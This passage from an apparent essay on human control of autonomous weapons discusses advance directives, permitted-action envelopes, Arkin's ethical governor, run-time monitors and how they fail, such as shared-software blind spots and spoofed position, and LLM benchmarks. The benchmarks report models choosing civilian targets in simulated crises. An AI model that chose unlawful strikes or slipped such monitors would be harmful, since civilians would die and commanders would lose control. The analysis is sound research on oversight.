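An extra sentence in the order about detours when the link is down would have settled what the vehicle could do at the tree. Devitt proposes writing such instructions systematically, in a document called an advance control directive. Before a mission, a commander authorises what a machine may do in foreseen situations, and the machine follows those instructions when nobody can intervene.

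The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists by working through scenarios in simulation. They slow the simulation down for systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as defences against cyberattacks, and speed it up for systems that are tedious to supervise, such as craft that patrol the ocean for long periods. They use the results to set the machine's options and the conditions that trigger each one. The directive also covers the machine's weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is suited to, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios and carries out the matching actions.

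A directive has a clear advantage over a machine that interprets intent, because the commander makes the hard choices with time to think and investigators can later see what the commander authorised. Devitt adds a condition from medical ethics, that consent counts only if it is informed. A commander who signs after hearing only half the facts about a weapon is not properly responsible for what it does.

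The proposal is modeled on advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. Devitt acknowledges that these directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that extensive research has not linked them to the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that the machine's side of the agreement will not change.

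The comparison is less favourable than that reply suggests. Patients' directives have had disappointing results even though a relative or doctor is normally there to interpret them. An advance control directive is for occasions when nobody is there to interpret it. Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander who writes a directive for a weapon accepts risks on behalf of people who never agreed to them.

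Detailed directives also bring back the weakness that mission command was meant to fix. Devitt uses Goose Green to show the danger of detailed plans, but a machine that executes predetermined sequences follows such a plan. A directive could allow the casualty vehicle a 10 per cent detour during a blackout if the soldier is stable. But it would not cover finding a second wounded soldier on the track unless someone had planned for that.

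Stated intent and advance directives can make up for some of each other's faults. The directive can specify which actions the machine may take, and the stated intent can guide its choice among them. The directive still needs an instruction for situations that match none of its scenarios. In those situations, the casualty vehicle might keep heading for the hospital, but a weapon should usually hold fire.

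## Setting the envelope of permitted action

A weapon's envelope of permitted action is the set of actions it may take on its own, within limits on target type, place, time, scale and other conditions. It restricts a weapon much as rules of engagement restrict soldiers.

Military pilots use "envelope" in an older sense, for the area within which a weapon can effectively reach its target. The pilot in Ekelhof's air strike had little to do except fly into that area. This envelope depends on range, fuel and physics, whereas people decide the envelope of permitted action. For example, the vessel guarding the convoy might be able to hit a boat ten nautical miles away but be permitted to attack only boats within two.

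### Five limits that overlap

The vessel's commander might set these limits:

| Limit | Setting | What the commander cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Small boats that have fired on the convoy | Attacking only people who are fighting |
| Area | Within two nautical miles of a supply ship | Keeping the escort with the convoy |
| Duration | 06:00 to 12:00 | Fighting only while the convoy is in the strait |
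| Number of engagements | Three, after which the vessel must ask | Catching a mistake before the vessel repeats it |
| Stopping conditions | An authorised person refuses, or the boat shows a white flag | Sparing civilians and people who have surrendered |

Each limit picks out a set of possible attacks. Let T be the attacks on a permitted type of target, A those inside the area, D those within the permitted hours, N those that keep the count at three or below, and C those for which no stopping condition holds. The envelope E is the overlap of all five:

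E = T ∩ A ∩ D ∩ N ∩ C

The vessel may make only attacks that belong to every set. Adding a limit can therefore shrink the envelope but never enlarge it, so commanders and operators can narrow what their superiors allow but cannot widen it. An operator's order to hold fire is one more limit, so it takes effect no matter who ranks higher, which is not the case under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules.

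The limit on the number of attacks is useful because software tends to repeat its mistakes. If the vessel's software misidentifies a particular kind of fishing boat as an attack boat, it will probably do so every time one comes past. With the limit, a person must review the situation after three attacks, even if 20 such boats are in the strait.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the vessel cannot determine whether an attack is inside the envelope. For example, if it loses its position fix, it can no longer determine which boats are within the permitted area. A design that only checks for evidence of a breach would let the vessel keep firing. It is more cautious to require evidence that an attack meets every limit before the vessel can fire.

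### Where the limits should lie

Makers of automated cars specify an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the driving system is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), add a moral operational design domain, the morally significant situations in which a system *ought* to operate. They want designers to state this domain explicitly and keep the system inside it.

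The set of situations in which a weapon works (O) can differ from the set in which it ought to operate (M). A missile defence might work well next to a busy airport, but an error there could kill hundreds of passengers, so it may be wrong to let the system fire by itself. The weapon's envelope should therefore permit attacks only in situations that belong to both sets, O ∩ M.

That overlap may be empty. Suppose a drone recognises fighters by their rifles, in a region where farmers carry rifles too. No choice of area or hours would leave only fighters in its view, so M is empty for that drone in that region. The two domains may also fail to overlap even though neither is empty. For example, a drone's cameras might work only by day, while the depot it is meant to attack is free of civilian workers only at night. In both cases the commander should not launch the drone, because no setting of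 the limits would make the weapon acceptable.

Some people think it is wrong in itself for a machine to select human targets. They would say the envelope of permitted action is empty for any weapon that does so, and designers cannot settle that disagreement by setting tighter limits.

### Stop or ask

American policy requires something like an envelope. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons calls for testing that gives sufficient confidence that weapons will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" and other relevant constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

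That wording dates from January 2023. It was still current in July 2026, when Just Security described a revision as pending, but it may have changed since. The presidential order, which CSIS dates to 5 June, required the revision by 3 September.

The 2012 version limited only time. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the 2023 version added the limit on area and allowed for others. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, takes the clause to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the 2023 version loosened the testing requirement. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would behave this way, and now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

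The clause sets no numerical limits on area or duration. A weapon that searched for targets across a whole province for a month would comply if its commander intended that. The requirement is close to the tracking condition, since the limits have to follow someone's intentions. It also has the same weakness, because those intentions could be reckless. Other rules, including the law of war, have to exclude reckless intentions.

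Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish control through a weapon's design from direct control by an operator. They treat the 2012 version of the stop-or-ask rule as a classic case of direct control. That description fits asking, which brings a person back into the decision. But a weapon that stops by itself is following an instruction that people gave it earlier. A weapon that has lost contact, for example through jamming, cannot ask, so the rule requires it to stop.

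Limits also affect how the department classifies a weapon. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody can confirm what they have found. Under the directive, they still count as semi-autonomous if they rely on procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only targets the operator selected. In effect, the operator selects the target by choosing when and where the missile starts searching. If a different ship has sailed into the search area, the missile may attack that ship instead.

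The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from the reviews that senior officials conduct before development and again before fielding. The main exemption describes an envelope of permitted action. It covers weapons that an operator supervises, that select objects rather than people as targets, and that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or vessel against attacks too sudden or numerous for a slower response. An approved weapon that is later modified needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

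### A captain's if-then statements

Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, links a ship's radar to its missiles and can fire at incoming threats automatically. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes how captains set limits on this automatic firing with doctrine statements, which are rules of the form "if a contact has these features, then respond in this way". The features can include a contact's speed, height, direction and failure to identify itself as friendly. The response can range from alerting the crew to firing unless somebody intervenes. The crew can also block all firing with a switch.

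A captain can prepare several statements before a deployment and activate only those that suit the situation. In a crowded peacetime sea lane, the captain might leave every automatic response off. If the captain expects an attack, they could activate a response to fast, low-flying missiles from a particular direction.

Within a statement, every condition has to hold, so adding a condition makes the statement narrower. But activating a second statement that permits firing makes the whole envelope wider, because the ship may then fire at anything that meets either one:

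E = E₁ ∪ E₂

A captain therefore has to understand the statements' combined effect as well as each statement. Two statements that are each sensible might together permit an attack on an airliner if the second was written for a different sea and nobody remembered to deactivate it.

This arrangement satisfies the tracking condition fairly well. The captain is aboard and can change the active statements when the situation or the captain's intentions change, and the targets are mostly missiles and aircraft, which are easier to describe by speed and height than a human fighter is by appearance. Sending a weapon away from its commander affects only the first advantage, which is reduced while the communications link works and lost if it fails.

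### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a different design in 2007, which he named the "ethical governor" after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. One part of the robot proposes actions, and a separate part, the governor, checks each lethal proposal before the robot can carry it out.

Arkin states the aim in terms of sets. In slightly simplified notation, P is the set of all responses the robot could make, and P_unethical is the set of lethal responses that would be unethical in the situation. The governor has to keep the robot within what remains:

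P_permissible = P − P_unethical

To decide whether a lethal response r is allowed, the governor uses a set of prohibitions F, drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a set of obligations O, drawn from the rules of engagement for the mission:

r is allowed if and only if r violates no member of F and satisfies at least one member of O

The second half of the test matters most when the list of prohibitions is incomplete, as it probably always is. Suppose the robot sees a kind of truck that no prohibition covers. A governor that checked only F would let the robot destroy it, but Arkin's would not, because no obligation requires it. If O is empty, the robot may not use lethal force at all.

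Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype of the governor in simulation in 2009. In one scenario, an armed drone found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. They based the scenario on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, when American forces held their fire. The governor blocked the attack because the rules protected cemeteries. When the rules allowed an attack, the governor searched for a combination of weapon and release position that would keep the expected harm to civilians acceptable, and blocked the attack if it found none.

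The prototype showed that a program can apply such rules consistently, but not that a drone can recognise a funeral, since the simulation supplied such facts. A governor that receives the label "military camp" for a cemetery will approve the attack without breaking any of its rules. The search for acceptable harm also needs a numerical limit, which the principle of proportionality does not supply.

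Arkin's group later adapted the governor for a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The governor checks for signs that the relationship is going wrong, such as a caregiver losing patience, and selects an intervention.

### Monitors that block actions

Safety engineers had developed a similar structure because complicated software is hard to verify. They let the software run the machine but place a much simpler program, called a run-time monitor, beside it. The monitor checks each action against set limits. If an action would break them, the monitor blocks it or hands control to a safe backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). American F-16 fighters have carried a related system since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a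 terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground.

A monitor works well for limits that a machine can measure directly. The convoy vessel can check the time with a clock and count its own attacks. Its position is only slightly harder to measure, although an enemy could send false navigation signals that cause it to calculate the wrong location.

The target type is much harder to monitor. If the monitor relies on the same software that classified a boat as hostile, it will miss every mistake that software makes. A second sensor helps only if it tends to make different mistakes, so a second camera adds little in fog that hides the boat's shape from both.

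Monitors also have to act early. If the vessel needs 300 metres to stop, the monitor must intervene at least 300 metres before the edge of the permitted area. For an attack, the last chance to intervene may be the moment of firing. If a munition flies for 40 seconds and cannot be recalled, a civilian boat moving at 15 metres per second can come 600 metres closer to the target before impact. The envelope should therefore exclude attacks that could become unacceptable while the munition is in flight.

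### Why a narrow envelope makes the same software safer

Suppose 1,000 contacts come within the vessel's sensor range during the passage, of which 10 are hostile and 990 are civilian. The vessel's software flags 99 per cent of hostile contacts as hostile, but also 1 per cent of civilian ones. On average it will flag 9.9 hostile contacts (0.99 × 10) and 9.9 civilian ones (0.01 × 990). Civilian contacts are so much more common that half of the alarms are wrong, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of contacts correctly.

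Suppose the limits on area and behaviour leave only 10 civilian contacts in scope, along with all 10 hostile ones. The software still flags 9.9 hostile contacts, but only 0.1 civilian ones (0.01 × 10), so about 1 per cent of its alarms are now wrong (0.1 ÷ 10). The share has fallen because the commander has stopped applying the software to 980 boats that it did not need to classify, not because the software has improved.

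This result depends on two assumptions. One is that every hostile contact stays inside the envelope. If the limits exclude half of them, the share of wrong alarms will still be low, at about 2 per cent, but the convoy will need some other defence against the five hostile boats outside the envelope.

The other assumption is more doubtful. The 10 civilian boats still in scope remain there because they resemble attackers in some way, perhaps by coming close at high speed, so the software may misjudge them far more often than it misjudges an ordinary ferry. If it wrongly flags 30 per cent of them, it will raise 3 false alarms alongside 9.9 correct ones, and about 23 per cent of its alarms will be wrong. That is less than half but far more than 1 per cent. Testers should measure the error rate on the contacts that get through the other limits, because the average over all shipping is a poor guide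 to it.

### Limits that stand in for something else

Every limit in the vessel's envelope is a proxy for something the commander cares about. The commander wants to attack people who are fighting, so the vessel looks for boats that have fired. Usually the people fighting are on those boats. But a fishing crew might fire a warning shot at people they take for pirates, and attackers might steer a boat full of explosives at a supply ship without firing.

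Even a stand-in that can be measured very reliably can be misleading. Just Security describes the Israeli Harpy as an early weapon that arguably met the American definition of autonomy. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters. A radar signal is easy to recognise and usually comes from a military site. But the signal is the same if the enemy has put the radar on the roof of a hospital, so the limit on target type cannot exclude that attack. Only another limit, such as a list of protected places, could exclude it.

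The Patriot shootings of 2003 show what can happen when stand-ins fail in war. In March of that year, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired believing they were under attack, with about a minute to decide.

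The system recognised such missiles by how they fly. The inquiry found that the system's criteria covered many missiles around the world and that nobody had tailored them to the threat from Iraq. A friendly aircraft descending towards its base could meet these criteria. Other safeguards also failed. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the battery's main communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not compare what they saw with the wider picture of the airspace.

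On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

A 2005 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance. Its figures resemble those in the convoy example, but on a far larger scale. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended more oversight by operators.

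More oversight would help only if operators had information of their own to add. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but nearly everything they knew came from the system that had made the mistake. A narrower envelope might have helped more. Limits based on the missiles Iraq was likely to have and the routes friendly aircraft used could have kept the Tornado outside the envelope, before anyone had to decide within a minute whether to fire.

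### When the scene changes after launch

Setting an envelope is what van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises. They contrast it with real-time control, which people exercise as the problem arises. Prior control gives people more time to think, but the earlier they exercise it, the less accurate their information is. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while still allowing people to make late adjustments.

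The older the last sighting of a moving target, the larger the envelope must be. Suppose a formation of tanks can move at 40 kilometres per hour. Ten minutes after the last sighting, the tanks could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of that position, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, the area is about 560 square kilometres. Doubling the delay quadruples the area the envelope must cover to guarantee that it includes the tanks, and a larger area will usually contain more vehicles that belong to somebody else.

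A fixed boundary does not remove this problem. Just Security considers restricting the drone swarm's search to the area where the brigade sent it, after the tanks it was sent to attack have scattered. Even then, it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt individual tanks, because the original decision concerned a formation that no longer exists. Every tank they found might be within the limits on type, place and time, but some might belong to a different unit that has just surrendered.

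One remedy is to let the envelope shrink with time. The commander could permit attacks on the formation for ten minutes after the last sighting, then only on tanks still grouped together for the next ten, and none after that without a new sighting. Another is to turn the assumptions behind the envelope into stopping conditions. If the commander approved an attack because a road was empty, any civilian vehicle appearing on it should stop the attack. This works only for assumptions that the commander can name and the weapon can check.

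### A death inside the limits

If civilian deaths fall within the planned area and the accepted level of harm, Umbrello attributes them to the briefing, not to a loss of control. He also assumes that a weapon can kill only civilians who are inside the envelope set before the mission. This is true if the envelope covers everywhere the weapon can physically reach, but not if it covers only where the weapon is permitted to operate, since a faulty weapon can leave that area.

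His main claim is right about some deaths. Suppose planners expect that an attack on a missile launcher may kill relatives of two guards in a nearby house, judge this proportionate, and go ahead. The weapon hits the launcher and the blast kills the relatives. People may think the judgment was terrible, but the weapon did what its planners intended and they knew the risk, so any mistake was in their decision.

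Now suppose the same weapon mistakes a minibus for the launcher and kills two passengers. The death toll is the same, and the minibus was inside the permitted area. But the planners accepted two civilian deaths only for the sake of destroying a launcher, and the launcher is still there. This was an unintended engagement in the American directive's sense, regardless of how few people died.

In a third, harder case, the weapon hits the launcher, but a family has stopped beside it to repair a car since the planners last looked. The planners had accepted up to five deaths, and the attack kills four. On Umbrello's account, the weapon was under control. But if the planners would have waited ten minutes for the family to leave, the weapon failed to respond to a change in their reasons. Under the tracking condition, this is a failure of control, at least if the weapon could have detected the family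 or somebody could have called it back.

The failure may still be nobody's fault. If the family arrived seconds before impact, no reasonable design would have saved them, and a human pilot would have killed them too. But if the weapon had circled for an hour with a camera that clearly showed the car, the planners or designers should have made the arrival of civilians a reason to stop. Investigators who asked only whether the death toll stayed below five would count the attack as a success in either case.

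## Moral reasons that cannot be written down in advance

Planners can program a weapon to stop when civilians arrive, because they can name that event and a camera can detect it. Other moral reasons are much harder to list. Details that nobody thought of before the weapon was deployed can affect whether expected civilian harm is excessive, whether a gesture is a surrender, and whether to spare someone who may lawfully be attacked.

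### Three cases that fixed limits miss

Proportionality forbids excessive harm to civilians, but, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes, the law provides no objective standard for "excessive".

Suppose a strike on a radio relay would probably kill four people living next to it. At noon the relay is carrying orders for the shelling of a town. By dusk the enemy has moved that traffic elsewhere, and the relay carries only routine messages about supplies. Four deaths might be proportionate at noon and excessive at dusk, but a limit on deaths set in advance would either permit both strikes or forbid both, because the expected number of deaths is the same.

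The vessel guarding the convoy stops attacking if a boat shows a white flag, but the law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, however they do it. Three men who have fired on the convoy might cut their engine, throw their rifles overboard and sit with their hands on their heads. A human lookout would understand at once that they were surrendering, but the vessel's rule would not cover them. Adding "hands on heads" to the rule would help only until another crew surrendered in some other way. A white flag is also not sufficient evidence of surrender, since a crew could raise one while a man under a tarpaulin aims a rocket launcher.

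Mercy is even harder to write down in advance, because the law permits the attack. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell later wrote that he didn't shoot partly because of the trousers, which made the man look like a fellow creature instead of a fascist. No sensible rule captures this, since a ban on attacking half-dressed soldiers would also protect one who was firing a machine gun.

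### A goal function that people set and revise

In *Governing ethical and effective behaviour of intelligent systems* (2019), Elands, Huizing and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, propose giving machines a numerical statement of human values. They doubt that rules are enough, because nobody can write one for every situation and rules sometimes conflict. They want a machine to decide as qualified people would if they had enough time and information.

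The proposed tool is a goal function, a formula that gives a value to every outcome an action might have. The legislature sets the ethical and legal part, which should hold for any operation. The government and military authorities add the strategic goals and the rules of engagement, and the commander turns all of this into a function for the mission. The machine estimates the current situation, predicts where each available action would lead, and picks the action whose predicted outcome has the highest value.

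The soldiers facing gunmen on the roof of an Afghan apartment building can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Let T be the share of the threat that an option removes, S the expected deaths among the soldiers and C the expected deaths among civilians. The weight on civilian deaths is c:

Score = 10T − 5S − cC

| Option | T | S | C | Score if c = 2 | Score if c = 5 | Score if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
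| Air strike | 1 | 0 | 2 | **6** | 0 | −30 |
| Approach on foot | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | **2** | −1 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The machine recommends the air strike at a weight of 2, approaching on foot at 5, and withdrawal at 20. At a weight of 2, one soldier's death counts as much as two and a half civilian deaths. A legislature that published this number would have to defend it, which is why Elands and colleagues want the public, campaign groups and courts to be able to inspect the ethical part of the function.

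The machine's decision also depends on how it handles uncertainty. The two expected deaths from the air strike might reflect a one-in-five chance that ten people are inside. Elands and colleagues mention that a machine can either average over such possibilities or compare the worst cases. If people are inside, the air strike scores −10 with the original weight of 2 (10 − 2 × 10), while approaching on foot kills one civilian and scores 1 (8 − 5 − 2). A machine that compares worst cases therefore approaches on foot, even with the same weights. Somebody has to choose between averaging and comparing worst cases, and that is as much a moral choice as setting the weights.

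Elands and colleagues keep the goal function separate from the software that works out how to achieve the goals, an idea they take from Nadisha-Marie Aliman, Leon Kester and others. In ordinary software, the manufacturer's programmers often build the goals into the code without stating them. With a separate function, lawmakers can revise the values without rewriting the rest of the software, and the machine is never allowed to revise them itself. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of feedback from governance through to operation.

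The separation is incomplete because someone still has to program the machine to estimate T and C, and those estimates contain judgments about what counts as a threat and who counts as a civilian. Like Arkin's ethical governor, the function cannot protect people the software has missed.

A goal function handles the radio relay better than a fixed limit, because the score of the strike falls as the relay becomes less useful to the enemy. But under a weighted sum, a large enough advantage could justify any number of civilian deaths. Elands and colleagues suggest adding some hard-coded "red lines", which would prevent this but bring back some of the rigidity of rules. Whether the function protects the men with their hands on their heads depends on what the software can recognise. It has no term for a detail like Orwell's soldier holding up his trousers.

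Critics object to translating complex judgments into numerical thresholds. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) describes this as a trend among armed forces that lets data overshadow humanitarian concerns. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces the trend back to the Vietnam War and warns that relying too heavily on models could make civilian harm seem normal.

A simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) gives this worry some support. A simulated human and AI assessed proportionality together and at first found a lawful balance, but the balance was fragile when uncertainty was high. The simulated military advantage then fell below zero, partly because the model tied it to the decision-makers' authority. An attack's real advantage does not depend on their authority, so the result partly reflects the model's design.

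Elands and colleagues let the commander veto a plan or abort a mission, but anyone who intervenes against the function may have to justify it to the judicial authorities. Elands and colleagues hope to relieve commanders of moral pressure in the heat of the moment. The rule could also discourage an operator from stopping an attack for a reason the function omits, which is when a human is most useful. It would be safer to require a justification for attacking against the function's advice but not for holding fire. Elands and colleagues acknowledge that their claims still need validation.

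### Matching the judgments of trusted people

Values are hard to put into a formula, but observing how good decision-makers apply them may be easier. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to build algorithms that decide as trusted people would (DARPA, 2022). It chose to work on medical triage, where medics must decide whom to treat first and experts often disagree. It planned to begin with small units in harsh surroundings and move on to mass casualties (DARPA, 2023).

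To score alignment, researchers first give trusted people difficult scenarios and use their answers to measure attributes such as how much risk they will accept. They then give an algorithm the same scenarios and see where its answers fall within the range of the human ones. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek says the programme measures trust by a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm.

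An early dataset, from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), covered six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. The researchers prompted language models to favour a high or low level of an attribute, then counted how often the models chose the matching answer. *ALIGN* (2025), a tool for comparing such models, includes a scenario with an injured thief and another patient. The unaligned model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. A model set to weigh moral desert heavily would have a reason to treat the other patient first.

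*Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes how a language model scores each option against a particular person's attributes and how those scores guide the decision.

The programme's evaluation team later settled on four attributes. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured how far people favour patients who were not to blame for the situation, favour their own unit, protect themselves, and search for more casualties instead of staying with the ones they have. Models that the team had aligned to a target matched it better than unaligned models did, both on all four attributes and on combined profiles taken from real participants.

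The team then tested whether this mattered to 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. Given a choice between an aligned and an unaligned AI, participants delegated to the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Their trust ratings also rose with alignment, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

These results show that a machine can copy a person's priorities, but those priorities may be wrong. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated, so an AI that matched a medic who favours his own unit would copy an unlawful preference. Because the reasons that move people can differ from the reasons that count in favour of an action, as the philosophers' distinction recognises, a sensible design would use someone's profile only to choose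 among options that are already lawful.

A profile also describes general tendencies. It might have shown that Orwell was lenient, but would not have predicted that a pair of trousers would matter to him. And none of these experiments tested decisions about whom to kill, which are very different from decisions about whom to treat first.

### Passing sensitive cases to a person

A machine could leave moral decisions to a human and only recognise when one is needed. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values such as physical integrity, privacy or freedom, and they want humans to make all such decisions. Their definition includes decisions to do nothing or to delegate, so a machine that treats a case as routine and handles it itself has arguably already made a moral decision.

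Designers could have the machine hand over every case in which its software is unsure, but this would miss cases where the software can identify something with high confidence and it is still unclear what to do about it. A drone might correctly classify Orwell's man as an enemy soldier with 99 per cent confidence, and so not hand the case over.

Sending nearly every decision to a person can also leave too little time for each one. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At that rate, one reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds per target. How to divide such decisions between people and machines is a separate design problem.

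### What language models notice

Language models could plausibly recognise sensitive cases, because they can respond to descriptions that nobody anticipated. They do well when a request is openly unlawful. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) asked eight models for help in breaking humanitarian law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the study's 322 prompts, and GPT-4o refused over 98 per cent. It calls this result encouraging but fragile.

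GPT-4o was less reliable when nobody pointed out what was wrong. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act for countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, and the average civilian casualty value of their strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall does not claim that these decisions have a single right answer, so the rise is evidence of inconsistency more than of a particular error.

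*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where a legal constraint applied, and Llama 3.2, a model small enough to run on a laptop, at 31 per cent. Compressing the small model further, as a designer might to fit it on a drone, cut its score to 7.5 per cent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total. Li and colleagues found that models mostly broke the law because they had not recognised that a constraint applied. This is a problem for a design that relies on the machine to recognise when it needs a human.

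Three experts in military law turned proportionality into a checklist, and three of the nine language models under test used it to grade the answers. A score of 92 per cent therefore measures agreement with the checklist. It is weaker evidence of judgment than it seems, because no checklist can settle whether an attack is proportionate.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules. The best model scored 95.4 per cent on average, but even strong models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions, so a model does not have to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

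Stronger models released since these tests would probably score higher. But none of the tests measured mercy, and all of them used written descriptions, which leave much of the noticing to the writer. A writer who mentions that a soldier is holding up his trousers has already decided that the trousers might matter, whereas a drone has to pick that detail out of a video.

### Acting for the right reasons

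In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser put forward two objections to autonomous weapons that do not depend on how well the weapons perform. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) summarises one of them as the argument that machines cannot exercise moral judgment because people would first have to reduce it to a list of principles, which nobody can do. The article replies that a machine might learn from examples instead of following a list. Language models have made that reply stronger, since nobody gave them a complete set of moral rules. *A case for “killer robots”* cites another reply, from the philosopher Burri, that a weapon need not be a sophisticated moral thinker if people confine it to uses where nearly all the harm it does is permissible.

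Their other objection is harder to answer with better technology. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires taking something to be a reason, which involves an attitude such as a belief or a desire.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
5. An autonomous weapon therefore kills without the right reasons, which counts against using it.

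To support the first premise, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a sociopathic soldier who attacks only lawful targets but cannot appreciate why killing matters. Many people would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers to war, even if they never broke a rule. Other considerations can still outweigh this objection to autonomous weapons. If human soldiers chose the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine only 5 per cent, the lives saved might well matter more. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, points out that real soldiers do not always act for ideal reasons, and argues that some autonomous weapons would be morally preferable.

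A related argument is that replacing soldiers with machines removes the chance of mercy. Being merciful means holding back from something one is entitled to do, out of concern for the person who would suffer it, and a machine that cannot understand what a life is worth cannot have that concern. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins make a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, where they claim that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other humans, who can understand the value of the life they take.

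Trying to meet both arguments by building an artificial moral agent, a machine with its own moral attitudes and judgments, would undermine the case for tracking. The machine would act on its own reasons and might disagree with its commander. An army that wanted such a machine would need some way to hold it responsible, which is the problem that tracking and tracing are supposed to avoid.

### A rescue nobody planned for

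A defender of tracking would reject the fourth premise. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the commander decides to kill and has the reasons, while the weapon only has to respond to them. In Sparrow's *Robots and respect*, much likewise depends on whether a robot does the killing or people use it to kill. The commander can even be merciful in advance, by ordering the weapon to spare unarmed soldiers who are running away.

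This works well for reasons the commander has thought about. A harder case is a drone with a jammed radio link that is on its way to attack an infantry platoon in a ruined village. When it arrives, the soldiers are digging villagers out of a collapsed house, a situation nobody who planned the attack had imagined. The soldiers are armed and have not surrendered. The blast would not reach the villagers, but without the soldiers they would die under the rubble.

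If the commander would have called off the attack without hesitation because she cares about the villagers' lives, then she had a reason to spare the platoon even though she never listed it. A drone that held fire because its goal function counted the villagers' deaths would be responding to that reason, and the defender's reply would succeed. But if the drone held fire only because the scene was unfamiliar, it would get the same result by luck, since it would also spare a platoon assembling an unfamiliar kind of rocket launcher.

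But the commander might have watched the video for a minute without knowing what to do. The platoon would be shooting at her own troops the next day, and she could have defended either choice. Until she made up her mind, the drone would have had no decision of hers to follow. If the drone had chosen for itself, it would have done what Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to. Orwell's case is similar, because he found his reason not to shoot only when he saw the man.

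The defender's reply therefore covers reasons that people already have but did not write down, not reasons they would have formed only on the spot. For those, the commander can at least decide beforehand that the drone should hold fire when it cannot contact her and the scene differs from the one she approved. Some enemy platoons would then survive to fight the next day, and the enemy might learn to stage rescues when drones are overhead. She can weigh these drawbacks before launch, when she has time to think.

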